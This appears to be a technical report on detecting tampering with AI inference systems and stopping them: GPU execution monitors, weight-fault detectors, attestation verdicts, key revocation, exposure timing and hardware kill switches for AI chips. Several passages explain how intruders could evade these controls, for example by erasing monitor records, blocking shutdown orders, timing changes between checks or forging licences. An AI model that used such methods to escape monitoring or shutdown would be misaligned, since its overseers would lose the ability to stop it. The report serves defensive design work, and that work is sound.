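- Whenever the main processor launches a program on the GPU, it records a hash of that program, the number and grouping of threads, and the point in the main program that made the request.
- On the GPU, it records each block or, in a faster mode, only the start of each function.

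A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each one separately would produce far too much data. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, that execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard has one thread make the record for its whole warp. If threads in a warp take different branches, the hardware runs each subgroup in turn, and each subgroup makes its own record.

The verifier checks the records against a map built in advance from a trusted copy of the workload. Every step must follow a permitted path on the map, and each launch must use a program and thread settings that the policy allows at that point. The launch check matters because an attacker could swap one approved program for another, and each would still follow a valid path. In the researchers' example, the attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a different genuine model that reports "no obstacle"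 for most images.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested the prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. They reproduced a known attack that overwrites a return address on the GPU. The attacked function jumped to another function in the same program instead of returning to its caller. The verifier accepted a normal run, and it detected the jump in the attacked run because the map had no line between those two points.

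This is good evidence that WarpGuard can detect one type of attack. The researchers argue from the design that it would also detect altered GPU programs, swapped programs and changed launch settings, but they did not test those attacks. The prototype does not yet check the main processor's records, and a person has to compare the launches with the policy. The prototype also identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash that does not resist deliberate forgery as SHA-256 does, so a secure version would need a stronger hash.

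Recording every step makes programs much slower.

| Workload | Slowdown, every block on the GPU | Slowdown, function starts only on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models, mostly for image recognition | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel, a set of general GPU benchmarks | 2.4 to 128 times (mean 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (mean 26.7) |

Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate and consider the faster mode practical for small devices. The overhead would be expensive for a hosted chatbot, since even a 1.9-fold slowdown means nearly twice as many GPUs for the same traffic. When every block was recorded, one object-detection model processed only one image about every 4.5 seconds.

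Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so dedicated hardware could reduce it considerably. Some CPUs already have circuits that record a program's path with less than 5% overhead. NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent, according to the researchers.

WarpGuard depends on an uncompromised operating system and GPU driver, so it is not designed to catch an intruder who controls the kernel. It does not cover GPU code compiled just in time, because no map of that code exists beforehand. It also keeps its GPU records in memory that the monitored program can reach, so a hijacked program might erase them before the main processor collects them. Sending the records more often leaves less time to erase them but does not eliminate the risk.

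A more basic limitation is that checking the GPU's execution path may not reveal altered weights. A neural network usually performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever its weights are. If an intruder replaced the weights with another set of the same size, the GPU could follow exactly the approved path and calculate different answers. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data on the GPU.

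The prototype also reports the result of a check without acting on it. The researchers describe a safety monitor that could halt or slow a robot after a failed check, but they did not build one.

### Memory faults and damaged weights

A hardware fault can also change the weights. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and a disturbance can flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Some flips are accidents, but *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) notes that attackers can also cause them without direct software access to the data.

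The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers usually store weights in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest digit bit of the weight 0.05 changes it by less than one part in ten million. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 17 followed by 36 zeros, which can overwhelm everything else in the calculation.

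Error-correcting memory is the standard hardware defence. It stores extra bits alongside the data and uses them to repair small errors and detect some larger ones. These bits show whether the memory still holds what a program last wrote there, so if an intruder writes a new weight in the normal way, the memory calculates matching extra bits and reports no error.

Another defence is to check the weights repeatedly while the model is in use. Sateesan and Dushku describe two earlier systems that do this. RADAR calculates checksums for groups of weights, compares them with stored values, and sets any suspicious group to zero so that the model can recover some accuracy. HASHTAG hashes the weights in the layers where faults do the most harm. These checks address the gap left after decryption more directly than a record of the program's path does. They could be used to trigger a shutdown if the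 intruder could not reach the checking code or the stored values.

Sateesan and Dushku take another route because some devices cannot afford to stop for every flipped bit. Restarting a satellite's computer over a harmless fault may cost more than ignoring it. Their monitor, TERMon, therefore looks for changes in how the model behaves. It was designed for small image-recognition systems and uses eight measurements:

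- the average and the spread of the input values
- the average value and the share of zeros in the network's first layer
- the largest value in a later layer
- the probability of the model's top answer, its lead over the second, and how evenly the model spreads probability across all the answers

For each type of object the model can recognise, TERMon learns a normal range for each measurement from an undamaged copy of the model. It flags any result with a measurement outside its range. The ranges are set so that about 1% of normal results would be flagged. Because damaged weights stay damaged, TERMon raises an alarm only when at least two of the last three results are flagged.

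If p is the chance of a flag on each result, and the results are independent, the chance of an alarm in any group of three is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For a healthy model with p = 0.0103, this is about 0.0003. A device making ten predictions per second would still raise a false alarm every few minutes. Requiring four flags in six results would reduce this to about one false alarm in 9.2 million predictions, or one every eleven days at the same speed. But it would detect the hardest harmful case in the tests within twelve predictions 93.6% of the time, compared with at least 99% under the original rule. These calculations assume that results are independent, and real results may not be. For example, a camera pointed at the same unusual object could produce several flags in a row.

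To test TERMon, Sateesan and Dushku flipped up to 500 random bits in a small image-recognition model with about 600,000 weights. They did this three times and examined the damaged model at six stages each time, which gave 18 versions in the 32-bit format. Eight versions kept their accuracy, and TERMon flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of their results, about the same as for an undamaged model. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their results, averaging 88.1%.

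The number of flipped bits was a poor guide to the damage. In one series, ten flips cut accuracy by 72.7 points, while another series lost no accuracy after 200 flips. In a compact 8-bit format, five of the 18 versions failed badly, and TERMon flagged all their results. All five contained weights that were no longer valid numbers.

These results show that TERMon can recognise a badly broken model. They provide little evidence that it can recognise a carefully altered one, because every version in the 32-bit test either kept its accuracy almost exactly or lost about half or more of its correct answers. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to give one particular false answer would try to leave the rest of its behaviour intact. Sateesan and Dushku tested only random faults and left targeted bit flips and other types of model to future work. A language model would also need different measurements,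 since it doesn't sort its inputs into a few fixed categories.

TERMon is much worse at detecting problems in the input. The researchers tested it on images with small, deliberate changes that had fooled the model. It flagged 1.3% of the images made with a simple one-step method, barely more than the share of normal images it flags, and 16.1% of those made with a stronger method that adjusts the image repeatedly. The researchers do not claim that TERMon protects against such attacks.

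The researchers built the monitor on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. It uses about 7% of the chip's basic logic units, or 3,733 lookup tables (LUTs). It reaches a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 billionths of a second at its top speed. That excludes the time to calculate the eight measurements. The prototype does this in software on an ordinary processor. An intruder who controlled that software could send normal values to the monitor, but the researchers exclude this attack from their threat model.

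TERMon sends its alarm to the main processor and, through a separate pin, to an external safety controller. An engineer could connect that controller to a power switch or a robot's brakes, but Sateesan and Dushku do not specify how the controller should respond and did not test the alarm with any means of stopping the system.

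## How does a failed check notify users and stop the workload, and how fast?

A failed integrity check stops nothing until word of it reaches a person or program that can act. In the design by Spina and colleagues, news of the altered system-call table in the opening example would travel like this:

1. A measuring program inside the TEE hashes the table.
2. The verifier compares the hash with the baseline, gives each layer a verdict, and combines these into one verdict for the whole machine.
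3. A component called the Publisher signs the verdict and sends it out of the TEE. The message also contains the machine's identity, the time, and a number that increases with every message.
4. The Enterprise Validator, a relying party that belongs to the organisation using the machine, checks the signature. It rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one, so an old PASS cannot replace a new FAIL.
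5. The validator has other systems respond. A key server can withdraw keys, a firewall can block traffic, an identity service can stop renewing the machine's credentials, and security staff can receive an alert.

Spina and colleagues do not list powering off the virtual machine as an action, so an operator who wants that has to add it.

The cloud provider controls the physical machine but does not receive the verdict. In the draft, it sees the results for its hardware and firmware but not for the software inside the TEE, because confidential computing is meant to keep the workload private from the provider. If only the kernel check fails, the provider has no reason to intervene, so the customer has to request the stop, usually through the ordinary controls for starting and stopping a cloud machine.

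### PASS, ALERT or FAIL

Each layer has its own set of possible verdicts.

| Check | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|
| Platform | PASS or FAIL |
| Each GPU | PASS, FAIL or not applicable |
| Image | PASS or FAIL |
| Runtime: kernel and applications | PASS, ALERT or FAIL |

Spina and colleagues combine the check results by fixed rules, ignoring layers that the operator has not switched on. A failure in any active layer, or on any GPU whose attestation the baseline requires, fails the whole machine and ends its trusted status. If no check fails but at least one returns ALERT, the overall verdict is ALERT, and the machine keeps its access while the validator receives a warning.

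ALERT exists because it is hard to predict everything a healthy program will do. An operator can first run the behavioural checks in a "learn mode", which logs unexpected actions without withdrawing trust, and then enforce the checks once the list of expected actions is reliable.

Operators cannot change how the verdicts combine, but they control much of what determines each verdict. Suppose the chatbot's server opens a command shell for the first time. If the operator enforces the application checks, the machine receives a failing verdict. In learn mode, the event produces an ALERT and the chatbot keeps running.

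The draft does not list learn mode among the things operators must disclose. A general requirement to publish anything needed to interpret the results probably covers it, but listing it would be safer.

### A stop built from ordinary cloud software

Google Cloud's Shielded VMs show how an operator can connect a failed check to a power-off using existing products. At each boot, the service makes two comparisons against a baseline, which initially comes from the machine's boot image. Google Cloud trusts that image implicitly when the customer creates the machine. The early comparison covers the firmware until it hands control to the bootloader, and the late one covers the rest of the boot, including the bootloader and kernel.

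In the tutorial on automating responses, Google Cloud builds the rest of the chain:

1. A machine boots, and its register values differ from the baseline.
2. The monitoring service writes a log entry recording the failure.
3. A rule that the customer has set up copies the entry to a message queue.
4. The message starts a cloud function, a small program that runs only when an event calls for it.
5. The function reads the result, looks up the machine's name, and sends Google's ordinary command for stopping a virtual machine.

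The hardware only supplies the register values. The function that stops the machine is a few dozen lines of Python, and it sends the same command an administrator would use to switch off an idle server. This makes the trigger easy to build and understand, but the stop depends on the log, the queue, the function and the function's permissions all working. If any of them breaks, no stop command arrives and the machine keeps running. The tutorial's design does not treat a missing message as a failure, as a fail-closed design would.

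Legitimate updates also change the register values, so the basic version would stop every machine that received a new kernel. The tutorial's extended version adds a database of approved measurements. The customer updates one machine, copies its new values into the database, and then updates the others. When another machine fails the comparison, the function checks the values of three registers on Linux, or six on Windows, against the database. If they match an approved set, the function updates the machine's baseline to the new values. Otherwise it stops the machine.

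The extended function ignores the early report and waits for the late one, because learning a new baseline replaces the values for the whole boot. If the function acted on an approved early report, it could also approve an altered kernel that nobody had checked.

Google Cloud includes a demonstration in which the user installs a kernel that lacks an approved signature and restarts the machine. Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved boot software, prevents the kernel from loading. The user then switches Secure Boot off and restarts. The new kernel and the changed setting alter the measurements, so the cloud function stops the machine. The user then adds the new values to the database and restarts again. The log still records a failed comparison, but the function finds the values in the database and leaves the machine running.

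Secure Boot prevents the kernel from running at all, while the cloud function acts on a report that arrives after the kernel has loaded. A malicious kernel would therefore run for as long as the log entry, the queue and the stop command take. Google Cloud gives no figure for this delay.

The service makes its comparison only when a machine boots, so it checks a machine that runs for three months without a restart only once, and a change to the kernel in memory never starts the function.

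### Ways to stop a workload

An operator can stop a chatbot in several ways, and some leave more of it running than others.

| Action | What it ends | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Powering off the virtual machine | Every program on the machine | Files in storage, from which the machine can restart |
| Killing the inference process | The model's replies | The intruder's own programs, which may restart the process |
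| Withdrawing keys | New decryption that needs the key server | Weights and keys already in memory |
| Withdrawing credentials | New connections to services that check them | Open connections, and services that do not check |
| Cutting the network | Traffic to and from users | A model that still runs but cannot be reached |

Killing the process is the least reliable choice after a kernel compromise. The command goes through the kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can block it or falsely report that the process has ended. Killing the process makes more sense when the failed check concerns a single application and the kernel check has just passed.

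A network block has a similar weakness if it depends on software inside the machine. Spina and colleagues place their filter for outgoing connections inside the TEE, where changes to the cloud's network settings cannot override it, but an intruder who controls the kernel could presumably remove it. A firewall outside the machine avoids this, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the platform operator can always block the network.

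Refusing to renew a machine's credentials can cut it off from services that check them. Spina and colleagues suggest connecting their verdicts to SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs short-lived certificates that identify them to one another. Only a machine that passes can renew its certificate. If users reach the chatbot through a gateway that accepts only servers with a current certificate, the gateway stops sending it their requests when the certificate expires, although the model is still in memory. Many programs check a certificate only when they open a connection, so the operator also has to close existing connections.

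The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a "ready-state" setting on confidential GPUs that tracks whether the system has passed attestation. If someone sets it to zero afterwards, the GPU's driver fails to load, and the only remedy is to reset the whole virtual machine. This resembles a shutdown mechanism, but the guide presents it as a mistake to avoid rather than a response to a failed check, and does not explain what happens to a model that is already running.

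Powering off the machine is the most complete of these actions, but it works best combined with withdrawing the keys. A stopped machine can restart from the same files, but without the keys it can't decrypt the weights. A sensible order would be to block outside traffic, withdraw the keys and then cut the power. However, cutting the power erases the machine's memory, which investigators may need to find out what the intruder did.

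### Would withdrawing the keys be enough?

Spina and colleagues recommend releasing keys to a workload only after it passes attestation and revoking them if any layer fails. They say the workload then "effectively becomes inert", but they don't report testing this. The way inference servers work suggests that this is true of some workloads but false of many chatbots.

A chatbot needs the decryption key for its weights only when it loads them. If the key server withdraws that key an hour later, the decrypted weights stay in the GPU's memory. The chatbot's server also has a private key that secures its connections with users. In the draft, the chatbot's server creates this key inside the TEE, so the key server never held it and cannot withdraw it. Unless something else stops it, the chatbot's server can keep receiving prompts, running the model and sending encrypted replies until it next restarts.

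Other designs depend on the key server more often. Suppose a chatbot keeps its users' past conversations in an encrypted database. If the key server decrypts each record on request, the chatbot loses access to the records as soon as the server refuses. If the chatbot fetched the database key at start-up and kept a copy in memory, it can keep reading the records, because revocation doesn't affect keys the server has already handed out.

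Cloud providers treat key revocation and shutdown as separate events in their settings. By default, a Google Cloud virtual machine does nothing when its key is revoked, and the customer has to opt in to a shutdown. Google Cloud's *EncryptionKeyRevocationAction* likewise offers a choice between only preventing new instances and also shutting down existing ones. The shutdown option would be unnecessary if revoking a key reliably stopped running software. Neither setting is part of an attestation system, but an operator could use one to shut down a machine when its key is withdrawn.

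NVIDIA's plans also deal mainly with start-up. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the results operators should see when testing a system. If the model provider disables a model's key, decryption should fail during boot or start-up so the service does not run with outdated access. If the key server is unavailable, the workload should fail closed. The list does not include disabling a key while the model is answering requests. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* includes an "emergency disablement" procedure, but it also works by stopping the release of keys.

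An operator could test the claim in an afternoon by loading a model, withdrawing its key and continuing to send prompts. Developers could also design a chatbot for which the claim is true. For example, users' clients could encrypt their prompts with a key that changes every minute, and the key server could release each new key only to machines that have just passed the check. A machine that failed would still hold the model's weights but could not read prompts sent after the current minute.

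### How users find out

Most warnings in these systems go to operators. Google Cloud lets customers set alerts for failed boot comparisons, and the signals in NVIDIA's list of failure modes are for the people running the service. Neither company describes a message to the chatbot's users.

Spina and colleagues have the user's client program check the machine's attestation report before the user sends any data. The client also confirms that the report contains a hash of the public key securing the connection, which ties the report to the machine at the other end. The client must abort if the hash does not match, the report fails verification, or the report is too old. Otherwise, it should remember the machine's certificate and refuse a different one later in the session.

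After that, the client can query the machine's current status, and a well-designed client could do so before each prompt. If the status were FAIL, or no response came, the client would stop sending data, close the connection and tell the user why. An ALERT is harder to handle because the draft lets the machine keep working. A client used for medical records might stop, while one used for recipes might only display a warning.

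The draft is inconsistent about whether operators have to provide the query. Its section on connections labels the query informative and says the server "should" offer it, but its section on users says services with the "Full" profile "must" provide one. The draft leaves the query's format and security to each implementer and does not set how often a client should send it. A client that queries once an hour would comply with the draft and could still send prompts to a failed machine for most of that hour.

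Several common features of web services make it harder for users to check anything:

- Many services receive encrypted traffic at a load balancer, which decrypts it and distributes it among servers. The client then sees the load balancer's key instead of the TEE's, and the comparison fails. Spina and colleagues believe that this affects most real deployments. They recommend load balancers that pass the encrypted traffic through unopened.
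- A client that reconnects can often resume an earlier session without repeating the full set-up. The attestation report from the original connection may be hours old by then. The draft suggests disabling this feature, limiting it to one checking interval, or having the client query the status before it sends data.
- Ordinary web browsers do not check attestation reports, so a service has to supply its own client program.

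GPUs add another difficulty, because checking their reports can depend on NVIDIA's online services. Spina and colleagues expect users' clients, by default, to reject evidence that relies on a company's online service. If the check used NVIDIA's service, these clients would therefore reject even a healthy chatbot unless the user made an exception for that service.

Existing services focus on refusing connections to servers that fail a check. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple's devices connect to a Private Cloud Compute server, which handles AI requests, only if its measurements match a public log of approved software. The blog also describes Confer, an AI chat service that runs inside a TEE and uses remote attestation. Both are deployed services in which the user's software takes part in an integrity check, but the blog doesn't describe either one warning users after a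 session has begun.

No deployed TEE service appears to have published a procedure for warning users of a failed check mid-session and then ending the session, though an undocumented one may exist. Such a procedure would be unusual because attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A service that does not repeat the check has no new result to report.

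### Requests in progress

Spina and colleagues do not specify what should happen to an unfinished request when the machine fails the check. A planned shutdown usually refuses new requests and finishes the current ones, so that no user loses an answer. After an integrity failure, finishing them lets an untrusted machine read more data and send more text that the intruder may have changed. It would be safer to cut the answer off and have the client mark the text already received as unreliable.

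A failed check also casts doubt on answers sent before it. If the machine passed at 14:00 and failed at 14:01, an intruder may have been reading messages and changing replies at any point in that minute. A useful notice would include the time of the last passing check, which the signed verdicts already contain, so that users could decide which answers to check again and which passwords or documents to treat as exposed. That time is only a guide, because an earlier compromise may have started and ended between two checks.

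The client should resend the request only after another machine has passed attestation. Repeating a question to a chatbot does little harm, but an AI agent may have sent an email or made a payment before the stop, and restarting its whole task could repeat those actions. The client or the operator would need a record of the steps the agent had completed.

Some of the data on the failed machine disappears with the shutdown. According to NVIDIA, once the driver of a confidential GPU has closed its session, the GPU must undergo a reset that wipes it before it can start another. The reset would remove the weights and any prompts held on the GPU. Conversations in permanent storage and any copies the intruder has already sent elsewhere would remain.

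### How long an altered machine can keep running

The exposure is the time from the intruder's change until the machine can no longer do harm. It consists of the wait for the next check, the time to process the result, and any delay before the stop takes effect.

The draft by Spina and colleagues sets a default interval of 60 seconds between checks. If an intruder alters the kernel just after a check and leaves the change in place, the next check will find it 60 seconds later. A change made at a random moment would be checked after 30 seconds on average. Thomas and colleagues measured about five seconds of processing on top of this, so the longest exposure would be about 65 seconds if the stop were immediate. A chatbot's server could be faster or slower.

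An intruder might instead prevent the machine from reporting. The draft's remedy is a dead man's switch, which treats silence beyond a set time as a failed check. The recommended limit is 2T, or 120 seconds. Suppose the last good report arrives at 12:00:00 and the intruder takes over one second later. A truthful report at 12:01:00 would reveal the change. If the intruder blocks that report, the switch acts one interval later, at 12:02:00.

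If the machine stops sending evidence, the Publisher issues a FAIL on its behalf. If the Publisher also stops reporting, the validator stops trusting the machine by default. The second rule is necessary because the Publisher may run on the same hardware, where a crash or power cut would stop both. The draft doesn't recommend a time limit for this rule, so an operator could choose ten minutes, which would weaken the protection considerably. The section on deceiving the trigger covers intruders who can forge or relay reports instead of blocking them.

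Depending on the method, stopping the workload can take longer than detecting the failure. Spina and colleagues recommend that a machine's identity certificate last no more than two to three intervals. If the certificate lasts three intervals (3T) and the machine renews it just before the FAIL, it stays valid for another 180 seconds unless someone revokes it. The table leaves out processing time.

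| What happens | Longest exposure at T = 60 s |
|---|---|
| Lasting change, immediate stop | 60 s |
| Blocked reports, immediate stop | 120 s |
| Lasting change, certificate left to expire | 60 + 180 = 240 s |
| Blocked reports, certificate left to expire | 120 + 180 = 300 s |
| Lasting change, only the weights' key withdrawn | Until something else stops the machine |
| Attestation only at start-up | Until the next restart, or longer |

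A server that handles 20 requests per second would process 1,200 in 60 seconds and 6,000 in 300, so active revocation matters more than a slightly faster kernel check. A client that queries the machine's status every 30 seconds can learn of the failure up to 30 seconds after the verdict, which may still be well before the certificate expires.

All the figures in seconds are proportional to T. With a check every 15 seconds, the first four rows become 15, 30, 60 and 75 seconds. Thomas and colleagues' much simpler mail filter ran at that rate with little loss of throughput. The draft also recommends that machines support checks on demand, so an operator who suspects an intrusion need not wait for the next scheduled check.

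These calculations assume that the change is still there when the check runs. Suppose an intruder needs only six seconds to copy some messages and then restores the kernel. If the machine takes an instantaneous snapshot at a random moment in each 60-second interval, the chance of catching the change is about 6/60, or 10%. An intruder who returns again and again runs a growing risk. The chance of at least one detection in n independent visits is:

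1 − 0.9ⁿ

This passes 50% at the seventh visit and 90% at the twenty-second. By then the intruder has had more than two minutes of access in total.

Random timing matters because an intruder who knows a fixed schedule can avoid every check, as in the earlier rootkit example. But it also makes the gaps between checks uneven, since one check may fall at the start of its interval and the next at the end of the following interval, almost 120 seconds later. The longest wait to detect a lasting change therefore nearly doubles, and the average wait rises from 30 seconds to 35.

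It also brings a healthy machine close to the dead man's switch's time limit. If two checks are 118 seconds apart and the second takes five seconds longer to report, its report arrives 123 seconds after the first, and the switch has already withdrawn the machine's keys. An operator could avoid this by allowing a longer gap between reports, or by having the machine send a signed message at fixed times while taking its measurements at random times.

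## What shutdown mechanisms have been proposed for the AI chip itself?

The stopping methods in the previous section all depend on working software or on a person willing to act. An intruder who controls the kernel can ignore any order that passes through it. This matters less on a rented server, because the cloud provider can cut the power from outside. The case for building a switch into the chip is strongest when the machine's operators want to keep it running. They may have stolen or smuggled the chips, or broken an agreement about how to use them. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

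As proposed, none of the main designs uses a changed software measurement as its standard trigger, although some could be connected to one.

| Design | What sets it off | What it disables | Who holds the key | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch with an outside monitor | An authenticated order from the monitor | The GPU's computing, fully or partly | The monitor, with a copy in the chip | Simulated circuits |
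| Authenticated watchdog timer | No signed message within a set time | Whatever is running, through a reset | The device's administrator | Prototypes on small devices |
| Embedded off-switches | A licence that runs out | Thousands of small circuits that the chip needs | Whoever issues licences, such as a regulator | Design on paper |
| Key-erasing enclosure | Someone cutting or opening the case | The secret keys inside | The module itself | On sale for security modules, not for AI chips |
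| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) | A broken rule, an overdue update or physical tampering | The AI chip, temporarily or for good | Whoever may change the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states | Design reports, and a prototype that measures power use |

### An order to stop

The most direct design is a small circuit that stops the GPU when it receives a particular message. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton University, argues that software safeguards run in the same layer as the model they constrain, so a capable enough adversary could get around them. The proposed circuit works as follows:

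1. A trusted monitor outside the GPU decides that the GPU should stop.
2. It prepares a 64-byte message, protected by a secret key and a tag like those on the encrypted model weights.
3. The circuit watches data on its way from the GPU's cache to its memory and picks out the message.
4. It checks the tag with its own copy of the key, and uses a counter to reject copies of old messages.
5. It disables the GPU's computing or slows it down.

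The circuit's operation is invisible to the operating system and the model, and there is no software command to bypass it. Forzani tested the circuit in simulated hardware on two open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. It accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones, and turned computing on and off as intended. The cryptographic part would occupy less than one millionth of a GPU's area.

Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or just under a millionth of a second at 1.5 billion cycles per second. The kernel checks in the previous section run once a minute by default, so almost all the delay would come from the monitor detecting a problem and getting its message to the chip.

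A changed measurement affects this switch only if the monitor responds to it. An operator could program the monitor to send the shutdown order whenever a verifier returns FAIL, but would then have to protect the monitor from the same intruder.

The order also has to reach the GPU's memory, and an intruder who recognised it could block it on the way. Forzani tried disguising it as ordinary sentences. The order is hidden in the sentences' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent meaning, so recovering it requires running a full model. Forzani names two weaknesses as the main things to improve: a language model can flag the sentences as improbable text, and the decoding program runs measurably differently from normal inference.

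Better disguise would not help if the intruder simply cut the monitor's connection, because a GPU that receives no order keeps running.

### Permission that runs out

A dead man's switch avoids this problem by stopping the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Engineers first built authenticated versions for small connected devices, such as traffic sensors and elevator controllers. An ordinary watchdog timer resets a device unless its software regularly restarts the countdown. This catches crashed programs, but malware can restart the countdown too. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* introduced a timer that only a cryptographically protected message from the administrator's server can postpone.

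In a system called CIDER, a server sends devices messages that keep them from resetting. If the administrator discovers an intrusion, the server stops sending the messages and the devices reset. Start-up code that the firmware cannot alter then checks whether the administrator currently approves the installed firmware, and replaces the firmware if not. CIDER goes further than attestation because the server can dictate what the device runs. Xu and colleagues built prototypes on three boards, including a Raspberry Pi module, and measured a generally negligible slowdown. They did not consider physical attacks, and they assumed that an attacker could not block the network indefinitely.

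*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) moved the timer into a TEE, so it needed no separate chip. The device generates a nonce, and the server returns a signed "deferral ticket" containing it. *GAROTA* (2021) objected that a separate microprocessor or a TEE costs far more than the cheap controllers in many devices, but this matters little for a data-centre GPU.

CIDER and Lazarus were designed to guarantee unconditional device recovery, but *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) showed that attackers could make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets and could block recovery by exploiting a flaw in the trusted firmware. These attacks matter less for a system meant to shut devices down, except that attackers could use them to cause false shutdowns.

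Xu and colleagues require a reset to cover every component that could interfere with the restart, so a GPU server would need more than a timer. Those components could include the main processors, the network cards and eight GPUs. Each GPU would also need a source of random nonces, the authority's public key, and start-up code that rejects unapproved firmware.

Some of the parts needed for an on-chip shutdown mechanism already exist. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for tasks such as management and security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that new firmware could make existing AI chips require occasional authorisation. However, only the manufacturer can sign such firmware. An attacker with physical access might also get altered firmware accepted by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks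 the signature.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's paper on off-switches tries to remove this single point of failure by putting thousands of switches in each chip. Each one is a small circuit with a simple but necessary job, such as sending data left or right, and works only while it has permission:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit's allowance is zero.
2. The circuit generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to a licensing authority.
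3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the circuit stops working.

An attacker would have to disable most of the switches without damaging the circuits around them. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Each switch needs about 40,000 transistors, so putting 10,000 switches on a chip would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. The switches hold only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract from them. Forzani's circuit, however, must store a secret, and if a manufacturer gave every GPU the same one, an attacker who compromised a single chip could forge orders to all of them.

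Reusing old licences would not work either. If a million chips had 10,000 switches each, and every switch received two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched one of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of switch on each chip, so that one flaw does not compromise them all. One kind, which uses no cryptography, shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority and requires each monthly licence to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years and about 100 licences (allowing for some restarts), an eavesdropper could know half the bits. About 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence would still be unknown, so Petrie estimates that forging one would take about 2²⁵ guesses, or a year at one guess per second.

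That estimate is probably too high. If every attempt brings a new nonce, some nonces will happen to ask mostly for known bits. The attacker supplies each bit correctly with probability 3/4 (certainly if it is known, half the time if it is not), so the chance of success per attempt is:

(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one attempt per second, this takes about three weeks on average. A longer delay between attempts would slow the attack, and the attacker would still have to defeat the other kinds of switch. Even so, the example shows why such a design needs outside review before anyone manufactures it.

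### Connecting a licence to an integrity check

A licensing authority could make these switches respond to failed integrity checks by requiring the machine to pass attestation before each renewal. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for firmware licences, which would depend on auditors receiving evidence that the chips had followed agreed rules. This would fix the main weakness of key gating, because a GPU with no allowance left cannot run even a model already in its memory.

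Such a stop would be slow, because Petrie recommends licences that last long enough to repair a broken network connection, perhaps days. A chatbot that failed its check just after a renewal could keep running until its licence ran out. The licence also limits operations rather than hours, so a chip left idle with the power on would keep its remaining allowance for later.

Shorter licences would require the authority to produce many more signatures. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each with 10,000 switches, would need a billion signatures per round. The authority would have to produce about 23,000 signatures per second at two rounds a day, and almost 17 million per second at one round a minute. Fewer switches, or signatures that each covered many nonces, would reduce the load but weaken the redundancy or complicate the circuit.

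### Enclosures that erase keys

Someone who owns a chip can spend months attacking it with drills, probes and lasers. Makers of cryptographic security modules have dealt with this threat for decades. Some build a fine conductive mesh into the module's case, along with sensors that continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the case breaks the mesh and changes the reading, and the module then erases its keys. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the module.

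Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although somebody broke an older IBM model. It is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state.

Heat is the main difficulty in adapting the enclosure to a data-centre GPU. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to cross the barrier. Petrie and Aarne suggest a very thin barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, or metal-coated foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a probe. A liquid-cooled system could keep its coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer the heat through the wall. Repairs are also difficult because the enclosure should not be opened. A larger enclosure is easier to design, but the more GPUs it holds, the sooner one of them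 will fail.

Erasing keys protects secrets but does not necessarily stop a GPU from computing. Designers could encrypt the firmware the GPU needs, so that erasing the key would also disable the GPU. But an attacker with one unencrypted copy of that firmware could revive every captured chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

Petrie and Aarne consider destroying the chip when its enclosure is breached. Capacitors could release a damaging voltage and would require relatively simple additions to existing boards. Antifuses, tiny links that become permanently connected under high voltage, could be scattered through the chip to make it inoperable, but the manufacturer would have to include them from the start. A more experimental option is nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy parts of the chip.

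An enclosure reacts to physical intrusion, so it would not have detected the rootkit in the opening example. In an integrity-triggered shutdown, the enclosure would protect the trigger from the machine's owner.

### FlexHEG

FlexHEG combines such an enclosure with a processor that can check what the AI chip does. The original memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes four layers:

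- A compliance processor decides whether a computation follows the current rules.
- An interlock makes instructions pass through that processor before the AI chip can load them.
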